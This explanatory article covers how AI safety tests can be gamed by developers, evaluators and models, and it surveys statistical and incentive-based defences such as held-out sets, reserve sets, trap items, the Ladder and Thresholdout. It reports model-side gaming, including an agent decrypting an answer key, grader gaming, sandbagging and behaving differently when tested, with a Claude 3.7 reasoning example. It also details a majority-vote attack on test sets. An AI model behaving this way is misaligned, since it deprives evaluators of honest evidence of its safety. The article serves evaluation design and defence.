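# Keeping AI Safety Tests Honest with Held-Out Items, Backup Scenarios and Detection Traps

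## How a safety test can be gamed, and by whom

A safety test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that helps someone decide whether to put the system into use. Most current tests examine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Some measure what the model refuses to do, and others measure what it can do. The score matters only as a sample of how the model behaves outside the test, and gaming a test means changing the score without changing that behaviour. Developers, evaluators and the models themselves can all do this. The usual defences, familiar from school exams, are to keep the questions secret, hold unused questions in reserve, and plant a few questions that reveal cheating.

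### A refusal test with a release behind it

One test of this kind helps determine which chatbots the Chinese public can use. Under the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, the company that offers a chatbot builds its own question banks. The main bank holds at least 2,000 questions on 31 kinds of risk, from the promotion of terrorism to breaches of privacy. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these at random and read the model's answers. They also use keyword lists and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to check the answers to a draw of at least 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the listed risks.

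A smaller test covers refusals. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from a bank of those the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. They draw another 300 from a bank of those it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. Much of the refusal list is political censorship. A Western laboratory would draw up a different list, but its test would work in much the same way, with hazardous requests, a pass mark and a *grader*, which is the program, model or person that scores the answers.

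In China, a model's release depends on the result of its safety test. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* describes the procedure, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, before the current standard. The company files its question set with the regulator and opens test accounts so that officials, or agencies working for them, can try the model before launch. If they dislike what they find, the company re-tunes the model and tries again until it passes. An employee of one Chinese AI company, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, recalled failing for no clear reason, guessing at what to change, and passing on the second attempt after months. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

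The company faces two tests. It writes and marks the one set out in the standard, so it knows the questions. Officials run the other with their own questions, which no official account describes. The difference matters because the standard suggests that developers use a bank of risk questions to optimise the model and then test it again. Neither the clause on training nor the clauses on building the banks require the tuning questions to differ from the grading questions. Practising on 2,000 dangerous questions may well help a model handle other dangerous questions, but a model that had learned little beyond those 2,000 could also pass a test on the same bank.

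A coaching trade has grown up around the test as well. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that specialised agencies now prepare companies for it, much as tutors prepare American teenagers for the SAT. (The headline merges two banks: in the standard, the 95% mark belongs to the refusal questions and not to the 2,000.)

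### Terms for the sets of questions

A *practice set* consists of published items that developers may use freely. A *held-out set* consists of items of the same kind that the evaluator keeps from the developer and out of training data, and uses only for grading. AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous prompts, has both. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) states that the two sets must come from the same distribution to be comparable, so that a model whose development neither set has influenced would score the same on both, within statistical error. The *score gap*, the score on public items minus the score on comparable held-out items, then measures how much exposure of the public items has inflated the result.

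A *reserve set*, or backup, is a set of unused items kept to replace a set that has leaked or worn out. *Rotation* is the planned replacement of items. A *trap item* is one that the evaluator plants to detect whether a test-taker has seen the test in advance or is cheating. The simplest related tool is the *canary string*, a unique random text in the test files. Developers can use the string to filter the test files out of training data, and a model that reproduces it has probably trained on those files.

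In the Chinese procedure, a question bank that the company tunes on serves as a practice set, whatever its official name. The officials' unseen questions come closest to a held-out set. The company must also update its banks at least once a month, which is a form of rotation, but the standard does not specify how many questions must change.

### What the developer can do

The most direct way to game a safety test is to train a model on the test items, and this can happen without bad intent. *Contamination* means that test items or answers reach a model through its training data or, during the test, through its tools. Developers gather training text from the web in bulk, so they can collect published tests by accident. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed a new evaluation programme to address this problem. NIST announced the programme in July 2026 and keeps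 the test data where developers cannot reach them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A developer can also leave the items alone and exploit chance by testing several variants of a model. A model that refuses 93% of hazardous requests in the long run is two points short of the Chinese pass mark of 95%, but on 300 random questions it will reach that mark by luck about one time in ten. If a developer has ten equally safe variants, each tested on a fresh draw of questions, the chance that at least one passes is roughly two in three. With twenty variants, it is nearly nine in ten.

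This kind of selection happens on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes developers who privately entered many variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points from a base of 1,200. Meta tried 27 variants of its Llama 4 model before one release, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). The same paper explains that an auditor cannot simply subtract the advantage, because the auditor sees only the submitted score, not how many variants were tried. The advantage also depends on how similar the variants are, since near-copies tend to pass and fail the same questions.

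Even if the questions in a held-out set stay secret, a developer that learns each variant's score can pick the variant that got the luckiest result.

### What the evaluator can do

An evaluator may also want a particular result. A testing company may depend on the developer for fees or access, and a ministry may want its national industry to do well. Such an evaluator can choose easy items, pass the items to the developer, rewrite the prompts until it gets the result it wants, or set the pass mark after seeing the scores. A developer that marks its own test, as with the question banks in China, has most of these options itself. Under the standard's guidance, the main bank should have at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and 20 on each of the others, but no level of difficulty is set.

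A held-out set makes this problem worse in one respect, because the secrecy that stops a developer from studying the items also stops outsiders from checking whether the items are any good. As a compromise, NIST suggests that evaluators share data on a representative subset of tasks and withhold the rest. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a reporting template in which evaluators record what secrecy measures cover their prompts, items and scorers, and what checks they ran for contamination. These records let readers judge the procedure, but readers still can't see the questions and must place some trust in the evaluator.

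### What the model can do

A model that has trained on test items may recall them. An *agent*, a model that can run code or browse the web, can also look for the answers during the test. In the BrowseComp case, a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* separates two risks. In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that improperly reveals the solution, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. In one of the paper's examples, a model that was supposed to exploit a specific weakness got credit for crashing a server with a flood of traffic instead.

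NIST argues that a solution that goes against the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement even if the model broke no rule in its instructions. Nor does it matter here whether the model knew it was cheating. In the Chinese test, for example, a keyword list will pass an answer that conveys forbidden content in words missing from the list, whether the model chose those words deliberately or used them by chance. The test also has people read a sample of answers, which is a sensible precaution because people and keyword lists tend to miss different things.

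The remaining possibilities depend on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can distort a result. A model may behave well during the test and differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Or it may deliberately underperform, which is called *sandbagging*. The argument does not require a model to have desires or consciousness, only to behave as if it were planning.

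Kovařík and colleagues also give an example in which a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, would misbehave at random on 1% of tasks. If an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, 1,000 clean tests lower those odds to below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model can tell tests from real use and misbehaves only in real use, the same results provide no evidence about whether the model is misaligned.

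### What can leak, and what each defence covers

Four different things can leak from a safety test, and the defences protect some better than others.

| What leaks | Who can exploit it, and how | Held-out set | Reserve set | Trap item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The items | The developer trains on them; the evaluator passes them on; the model recalls them | Protects while it stays secret | Replaces the leaked items | Can expose the leak, for example through a canary string |
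| The answer key | The developer trains on the answers; the evaluator leaves them within reach; the model looks them up | Protects only if the key is also out of reach of the model's tools | Supplies new items with a new key | Can expose use of the key, for example through a planted wrong answer |
| The format | The developer trains on look-alikes; the evaluator never varies the template; the model picks up the style | Protects little, since its items resemble the practice set | Helps only if its items follow a different design | Can expose it, through harmless items in the style of hazardous ones |
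| The fact that a test is under way | The developer builds in test-only behaviour; the evaluator leaves cues; the model adjusts its conduct | Does not protect | Does not protect by itself | Can expose a change in conduct, but a clumsy trap is itself a cue |

The answer key matters less on a refusal test than on a knowledge test, because everyone knows the right response to a request for bomb-making instructions. Only the grader's treatment of borderline cases is still worth hiding. On a refusal test, the format matters more than the answer key. If all the hazardous items share a certain tone or layout, a model can score well by refusing whatever looks like them. This is called *format learning*, because the model learns how tests are typically built and need not memorise any particular item. A held-out set is weak against format learning because its items are, by definition, of the same kind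 as the practice items and so share their style.

The Chinese bank of questions that a model should answer gives some protection here because it includes questions on the political system, ethnicity and history, which are close to the forbidden subjects. A model that had learned only to refuse anything sensitive would refuse many of these too and exceed the 5% ceiling on refusals. These questions therefore work partly as trap items, though the term does not appear in the standard.

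### Which way gaming moves the score

How a test is gamed depends on which result benefits the test-taker. A *safeguard test* checks whether a model's protections hold. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing bodies, describes this work as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and says evaluators can automate one form of it, refusal testing. A high score benefits the developer, so gaming pushes the score up. A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help someone build a biological weapon. A high score on this kind of test may bring restrictions or block the release, so both a developer in a hurry and a strategic model have reason to push it down.

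Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a small example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The test documents stated that strong performance in biology would prevent deployment, and the model's written reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers on purpose. The reasoning then concluded that the exercise was probably a check on the model's honesty, and the model submitted the correct answers.

A developer can get the same low score without the model's cooperation, by testing it with poor prompts, too few attempts or no tools. This is called *under-elicitation*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model.

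Held-out items are much better at catching inflated scores than deflated ones. A model that has memorised a public test will usually do worse on fresh questions, and the gap between the two scores reveals the memorisation. A sandbagging model can fail fresh questions as easily as old ones, so the gap may be close to zero. Contamination raises the score on a capability test, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. That error is safer for the public than the opposite one, unless it cancels out sandbagging on the same test. Commercial motives can push scores either way. A developer may want a high score on a hacking benchmark for its sales material and a low one for its safety report, and both documents may use the same questions.

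## Statistical theory: what a held-out set guarantees and how reuse wears it out

A held-out set provides a mathematical guarantee of how much a model's score on the set can differ from the score it would get on all items of that kind. The guarantee is strongest the first time an evaluator uses the set. It weakens as results go back to the developer, at a rate that depends mostly on how much each result reveals.

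### One model, scored once

Suppose an evaluator draws n items at random from a large population of possible items, keeps them secret, and scores one finished model on them once. The model has a true rate, the share of the whole population it would get right, and the score is an estimate of that rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the error. The chance that the score misses the true rate by more than ε is at most

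2 × exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 items, the chance of an error above 5 points is at most 2 × exp(−5), or about 1.3%. If the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of being wrong, the margin is 4.3 points, so a score of 90% supports a true rate between 85.7% and 94.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The inequality is conservative because it holds for any true rate. For a model whose true rate is 90%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.9 points.

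The guarantee holds only if the items are a random sample of the population that matters and nothing about them has influenced the model. Secrecy helps only with the second condition, so a secret set of badly chosen questions still gives an accurate estimate of performance on the wrong population.

### The best of many variants

If the evaluator scores k finished models on the same n items, the simplest bound on the risk of a bad estimate is the sum of the risks for each model, 2k × exp(−2nε²). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, starts from this formula. The margin ε grows slowly with k. On 1,000 items, it rises from 4.3 points for one model to 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000.

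Every score, including the winner's, then lies within the wider margin, but the winner's score is biased upwards. Take 27 variants, the number that Meta tried privately on Chatbot Arena, and suppose that all of them have a true rate of 80% on a test of 500 items. The standard deviation of one score is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or 1.79 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.00 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant therefore scores about 3.6 points too high, at 83.6%, although it is no better than the rest. (The exact binomial distribution has a slightly shorter upper tail at 80%, which brings the figure down to about 3.5.)

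This calculation assumes the variants' errors are uncorrelated. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75 instead, the bias halves to about 1.8 points. Selection bias is also easy to remove if the developer picks the winner on one set and the evaluator scores it once on another, where its expected score is 80%.

### When each score shapes the next submission

*Adaptive reuse* is repeated scoring on the same set, where each result shapes the next submission. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts an experimenter who designs all the models before scoring any on the test set with one who sees the earlier models' scores before designing the next.

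Hoeffding's inequality applies when the experimenter designs every model before seeing any scores. It bounds how much a fixed model's score is likely to vary across random draws of items. An experimenter who designs each model after seeing earlier scores would have built a different model if the draw had been different, so the model partly depends on the items. Adding up each model's risk of a misleading score doesn't solve this, because that requires a list of models that could have been written down beforehand.

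Blum and Hardt show the damage from reuse with an attack that requires no skill. In the competitions they studied, contestants could see the questions but not the answers. The attack also works on secret questions if developers submit programs, because a program can scramble each question's text in an arbitrary way and use the result to choose yes or no. On a test of 1,000 yes/no items, the attack works as follows.

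1. Submit 100 programs that answer at random, each of which always gives the same answer to the same question.
2. Record the 100 scores.
3. Reverse all the answers of every program that scored below 50%.
4. Build a final program that answers each question as the majority of the 100 would.

Each random program scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.58 points. The average distance from 50% is 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.26 points. After the reversals no program scores below 50%, so the average score on this particular set is 51.26%. On any one item, about 51.26 of the 100 votes are therefore correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5 votes. The majority is wrong only if the count falls more than 1.26 votes below that average, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a correct majority is 60%, which matches the figure usually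 given for this attack.

The published version is a little weaker because it discards the losing programs, whereas step 3 reverses them. That leaves about 50 voters and a score near 57%. In both versions, the final program scores 50% on fresh items.

The inflation is roughly √(k/n)/π for k submissions and n items, as long as k is well below n. It grows much faster than the bias from picking the luckiest submission:

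| Random submissions | Best single score on 1,000 items | Score after majority vote | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% | 50% |

For 100 models fixed in advance, the margin was 6.4 points. The attack exceeds that margin, producing an error of 10 points with 101 submissions.

On a refusal test, the trick reveals little beyond how the grader treats borderline requests.

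Overfitting of this kind does not require bad intent. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a common routine in which an analyst picks the variables that correlate with the outcome in both the training data and the held-out data, combines 500 of them into a classifier, and checks it on the same held-out data. The data were pure noise, with 10,000 records in each set, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set.

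### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report less. A leaderboard only has to show the best score so far accurately, so developers do not need a number for every attempt. The evaluator fixes a step size, say 2 points, and does the following for each submission.

1. Compute the score in private.
2. If it beats the published best by more than the step, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
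3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

A developer whose model falls short learns only that it fell short, so the majority-vote attack gains little information. Among 100 random submissions, about five on average set a new record, and fewer do so by a clear step, so the attacker gets only a handful of useful votes. Blum and Hardt ran the attack against 4,000 hidden labels. Ordinary reporting produced a heavily inflated score, while the Ladder's score stayed within the error expected from chance alone.

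The proof works by counting the possible sequences of published scores. Scores run from 0 to 1, so if every published improvement is at least η, there can be only about 1/η of them. That leaves relatively few possible sequences, and each leads a given developer to one definite next submission. One could in principle list all these submissions in advance, so it is legitimate to add up the risks again. The error of the published best is then at most of the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, which depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm.

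This numerical guarantee is weak for tests of realistic size. For 100 submissions and 1,000 items, the paper's formula gives a 95% margin of about 33 points, even with the most favourable step size. With 10,000 items, the margin is still about 15 points. Experiments provide better evidence for the Ladder. It held up under attack, and when Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition through a version that sets its own step size, the rankings barely changed.

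The Ladder assumes that the items are a random sample and that each developer has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Blum and Hardt's more conservative arrangement, with one Ladder for each rank on the board, does not assume one account per developer.

The Ladder also assumes a single score, but safety tests often report several. The Chinese standard, for instance, covers 31 kinds of risk. When a test reports results by category, a submission can set a new best under many different weightings of the categories, and each new best releases information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the number of items needed can grow exponentially with the number of categories. When the number of categories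 is proportional to the logarithm of k, the test needs on the order of √k items, the same order as a test that gives every submission an accurate score.

They also attacked four existing language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending every question to one of two models. They made thousands of submissions per benchmark, then combined the useful rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the combined rule came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials on average. When it showed the category scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten in every category, the figure was 95.2%.

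These leaderboards had no minimum step. On HELM Capabilities, a benchmark with five scenarios, a half-point minimum step cut false wins from 56% to 8.4% for overall records, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% for category scores. The attacks show that a weakness exists, but Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often it affects ordinary development.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed their reusable holdout, *Thresholdout*, for an analyst who has a training set and wants to know whether results on it generalize. In a safety test, the practice set can serve as the training set. The evaluator chooses a threshold, perhaps 4 points, and a limit on the number of failed checks.

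1. The developer submits a model, and the evaluator scores it on both the practice set and the held-out set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, which the evaluator blurs with a little random noise, the developer receives the practice score.
3. If they differ by more, the developer receives the held-out score with noise added, and the evaluator takes one off the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering.

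If a developer's practice score holds up on the held-out set, the developer learns only that. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics so that no single record has much effect on the answer. Here it keeps any single test item from having much effect on what the developer learns.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true rate as long as the number of overfitted submissions stays below the budget. The number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions and roughly with the square root of the budget. A long series of submissions that don't overfit therefore requires few extra items, and only overfitted submissions use up the budget.

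This theorem also requires a very large held-out set. By its formula, answering 100 submissions to within 10 points, at 95% confidence and with a budget of one, would take about 1.4 million items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use. In their noise experiment, they ran Thresholdout with looser settings on 10,000 held-out records, and it prevented the false 63% result.

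Thresholdout assumes that the held-out items are independent draws from one population and that the developer has no other access to them. The proof holds for any practice set, but in actual use the practice and held-out items have to be comparable. If the held-out items happen to be 5 points harder than the practice items and the threshold is 4, most honest submissions will use up some of the budget.

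A one-sided version uses up the budget only when the practice score is too high, which suits a safeguard test. For a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator would instead use it up only when the score is too low. Any other estimate can also replace the practice score, so a developer could state a figure and let the evaluator confirm or correct it.

### Returning a single bit

An evaluator can go further and withhold the scores altogether. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a Ladder that reveals to the developer only whether a submission improved on the best so far. The developers were AI agents that wrote and trained models on eight datasets. Their results were not measurably worse with this one bit of feedback than with full scores.

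The guarantee is also tight enough to be useful. With 5,000 items and at most 50 submissions, the margin is 2.4 points at the first reported improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. It grows because each reported improvement multiplies the number of possible histories. With 1,000 items, the same formula gives margins of 5.3 and 10.5 points.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to systems that modify themselves and keep the changes that score better. Its method returns only whether a change is accepted, and it divides an overall error allowance, such as 5%, among all possible sequences of decisions. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence. Suppose the system proposes one change per round, the test has 1,000 items, and the old and new versions get different results on 10% of them. By the paper's formula, the smallest improvement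 the test can reliably detect is 3.2 points in the first round, and 5.4 points in the tenth if two earlier changes were accepted.

In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, a language model proposed changes to a classification program over 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under competing methods were not real improvements. Their method accepted no such changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best competitor's. They tested only one fairly simple task, although they repeated the experiment 30 times at each of two test sizes.

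### Milder in practice than in theory

The theorists at first expected real leaderboards to show overfitting. The Dwork group's earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), cited Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, as clear evidence that reusing a test set causes it. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, used for scores during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking.

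*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. In the 34 scored by accuracy, the two scores were close in all but one, whose organisers had not split the data at random. The best submissions showed slightly more overfitting, but typically less than 1 point. The other clear exceptions had very small test sets. One had 90 public items, and another had about 4,000, but these were brain recordings from only seven people.

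Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images and little of it to adaptive reuse. Improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones.

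Several explanations have support. Competing models tend to make similar mistakes, so there are fewer distinct submissions than it seems. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that attacks get harder as the number of possible answers rises, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes rather than two. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues argue that good strategies can be described briefly. In their experiments, a fresh agent given a 32-token description, a few words of shorthand, matched the original model at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short can't contain much information about individual test items.

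However, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches over training settings and found that reuse did some harm in about 40% of runs. The reassuring results also come from people who were mostly trying to build better models. When Bertran and colleagues instead gave their agents direct access to the test items and told them to maximise the score by any means, the score on those items was inflated by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A safety test with a few hundred yes/no items, and a release depending on the result, is closer to the worst case than ImageNet is.

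### Testing a score gap

Suppose a model scores 90% on the public items and 85% on comparable held-out items. Chance might explain the 5-point gap. The standard error of the gap is the square root of p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of more than about two standard errors.

| | 1,000 items in each set | 200 items in each set |
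|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 1.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 95% interval for the true gap | 2.1 to 7.9 points | −1.5 to 11.5 points |
| Chance of so large a gap, in either direction, if there is no true difference | 0.07% | 13% |

The gap is clear with 1,000 items in each set but inconclusive with 200. The inconclusive result isn't evidence that the model is clean, because the interval includes a true gap of 11 points. An evaluator needs about 680 items in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at these score levels.

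Roelofs and colleagues use a check with less algebra. They pool the items from both sets, leave the model's right and wrong answers unchanged, and work out how often a random split into two sets would give a gap at least as large as the observed one. In this example, that happens in about one split in a thousand with 1,000 items in each set, and about one in six with 200.

Both methods assume that items are independent. Fifty paraphrases of one request carry little more information than a single request, so an evaluator whose items come in families should count or reshuffle whole families. An evaluator who tests 20 clean models at the 5% level should also expect one false alarm on average.

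A clear gap still does not identify its cause, as the ImageNet replication showed. If the held-out items are harder, every model will show a gap. A model completed before the public items came out is a useful comparison. If it scores the same on both sets, difficulty is unlikely to explain another model's 5-point gap.

### When to open a reserve set

If the items themselves leak, the set is no longer usable and the evaluator needs the reserve immediately. To guard against gradual wear, the evaluator needs to set a limit on reuse in advance, because someone may rely on an inflated score before a score gap becomes clear.

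The majority-vote attack supplies a simple limit for an evaluator who returns full scores. The attack inflates the result by about √(k/n)/π. If m is the largest inflation the evaluator can tolerate, written as a fraction, then setting the two equal gives k = π²nm², or roughly

k = 10 × n × m²

With 1,000 items and a tolerance of 5 points, the evaluator should open the reserve after 25 scores, or after nine if the tolerance is 3 points. With 300 items, the limits are seven scores at 5 points and two at 3 points. The evaluator must count every variant submitted by the developer or by any partner it shares results with. The rule allows for ordinary sampling error and one known attack on yes/no items, so it is an outer limit and not a guarantee. Most honest developers would do less damage in the same number of attempts, and reporting scores by category would lower the limit.

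An evaluator who returns only "pass" or "fail" can wait much longer before opening the reserve. Until the first pass, developers have seen only fails, so each submission could have been specified in advance, and the ordinary formula for k fixed models applies. Counting only errors in the developer's favour, the 95% margin on 1,000 items is 3.9 points for one attempt, 5.1 for ten and 6.2 for 100. A hundred attempts therefore add 2.3 points to the margin, whereas an attacker who received 100 full scores could inflate a result by 10 points. The evaluator can build the margin into the pass mark and open the reserve after the first pass or when the planned number of attempts runs out.

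The reserve set should come from the same random draw as the set it replaces. Otherwise, a change in scores may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the used one to a validation set after each round. Developers can then keep tuning against the old set, while the final grade comes from items that have never been used for scoring.

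## Incentive theory: when secrecy improves behaviour and when it backfires

Keeping a test secret can change what a developer works on, as well as how much people can trust the score. A developer that knows which hazards a test covers can put all its safety effort into those, while one that doesn't know has to spread its effort or guess. Economists treat this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Here the evaluator decides what to reveal about the test, and the developer then decides where to direct its effort.

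### Announcing the topics or hiding them

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to the policing of speeding. Police who cannot watch every road can either announce where they will be, so that drivers at least slow down there, or keep their locations secret. Whether it is better to announce what an exam will cover or keep it secret depends on the costs of learning and of monitoring.

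The same reasoning applies when a safety test could cover 20 categories of hazard but the evaluator can afford to test only five. Making the model handle a category safely costs the developer c, and failing a tested category costs it P in fines or lost sales.

If the evaluator announces the five categories, the developer repairs those five, as long as c is less than P, and ignores the other 15. If the evaluator draws the five at random and keeps them secret, each category has a one-in-four chance of being in the test, so leaving it unrepaired costs P/4 on average. A developer that looks only at average costs will repair all 20 categories if P/4 exceeds c, and none otherwise. With a penalty of $10 million, the outcomes are:

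| Cost of one repair | Repairs if the five are announced | Repairs if the five are secret |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5 | 20 |
| $4 million | 5 | 0 |
| $12 million | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy backfires in the middle row. Repairing everything would cost $80 million, while repairing nothing brings expected penalties of $50 million, so the developer repairs nothing. To get all 20 repairs at the same repair cost, the evaluator would have to test nine secret categories instead of five, or raise the penalty above $16 million. Lazear similarly argues that schools should tell students who find learning difficult exactly what the exam requires, because these students need concentrated incentives.

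An evaluator can also announce some test categories and draw the rest secretly. Suppose ten categories cost $1 million each to repair and the other ten cost $6 million each. If the evaluator draws five categories in secret, the developer repairs only the ten cheap ones. If the evaluator instead announces three of the expensive categories and secretly draws two of the cheap ones, the expected penalty on each cheap category is $2 million. The developer then repairs all ten cheap categories and the three announced expensive ones.

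Many safety tests lead to a single decision about release, with no separate fine for each failure. In this case, release is worth V and the model must pass all five tested categories. If the five are secret, the developer again does best to repair all 20 categories when V exceeds 20c and none otherwise. The first four repairs add nothing to the chance of passing, while the last raises it from 75% to 100%. If the evaluator announces the five, the developer repairs only those, and V only has to exceed 5c to make that worthwhile.

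### What the developer expects to find in the test

These calculations assume that the developer knows the list of categories and the odds. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses a game in which each side may be unaware of some of the tasks that matter. It proves that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome, because the developer has no reason to work on anything outside the set. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best to prepare for whatever it believes the set might contain. A developer that overestimates the evaluator may even work on hazards the evaluator has never thought of. But secrecy helps little if the developer expects only the usual topics, because it will neglect the rest.

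In Truong and colleagues' repeated game, this advantage shrinks over time because the developer sees the tasks after each round and gradually learns which topics the evaluator tends to choose. They simulated this with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. The evaluator initially knew only 90 of the questions, which drew on four of the eight underlying skills. When the evaluator kept drawing from the same topics, the developer's effort drifted further from what society needed, and did so faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator kept adding missing topics, the gap grew at first and then shrank.

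This complicates the rule that a reserve set should come from the same random draw as the set it replaces, because fresh items from that draw also confirm the developer's guess about which topics matter. An evaluator may need one reserve for comparison over time and another that covers new topics. However, the simulated developer is an idealised learner, and an evaluator who returns only scores, not tasks, would reveal much less.

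### Hiding how much each part counts

An evaluator can announce every topic and still hide how much each one counts. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the examiners would choose. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when this holds for an employee with two tasks. The employee finds one task easier, and only the employee knows which. The employer wants a balance of both and pays a fixed rate for performance on each.

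If the employer publishes the rates, at least one type of employee will concentrate on the easier task. Offering a choice of contracts does not solve the problem. Ederer and colleagues propose that the employer commit to a coin toss between two pay scales, one favouring each task, and reveal the result only after the work is done.

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between biological and cyber hazards. Raising the biology score by one point takes one unit, and raising the cyber score by one point takes 1.1. The final score will weight the two areas either 90:10 or 10:90, with both equally likely. If the developer puts all its effort into biology, it scores either 9 or 1, for an average of 5. If it improves both areas equally, it scores about 4.8 under either weighting. A developer that dislikes risk will give up the extra 0.2 points on average for a certain score.

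A pass mark can reverse that preference. The balanced developer is sure to pass if the pass mark is 4. If the mark is 6, it is sure to fail, while the developer that put all its effort into biology passes half the time. Hidden weights therefore encourage balance only if a balanced effort is enough to pass.

Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme beats the coin toss if the employee has no private information about the tasks, if the employee hardly minds risk, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort across the tasks. The coin toss also requires the employer to pay employees extra for the risk they bear. It does best, for example, when the employee only slightly prefers one task to the other, or when the employee strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately.

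They also restrict the employer to pay that rises in a straight line with performance. They acknowledge that a more complicated published formula could achieve the same result for less money, but consider such formulas too hard to describe and understand. That objection is weaker in safety testing, where an evaluator can announce that a model's grade is its score in its weakest category. This rule is easy to understand and rewards balance without secrecy.

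### Making the verdict partly random

Employees in that analysis do real work, even if on the wrong task. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) assumes that applicants can improve only their appearance. In one of its examples, half the applicants are qualified. Approval adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and an unqualified applicant can pass for a qualified one by giving up 0.5. Any fixed rule is right only half the time. If the evaluator approves everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants fake it, and if it rejects everyone, it turns away all the qualified ones.

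Braverman and Garg solve this by approving everyone who looks qualified and a randomly chosen half of those who do not. Faking then raises the chance of approval from 50% to 100%, which is only enough to break even, so nobody fakes. The evaluator is right 75% of the time.

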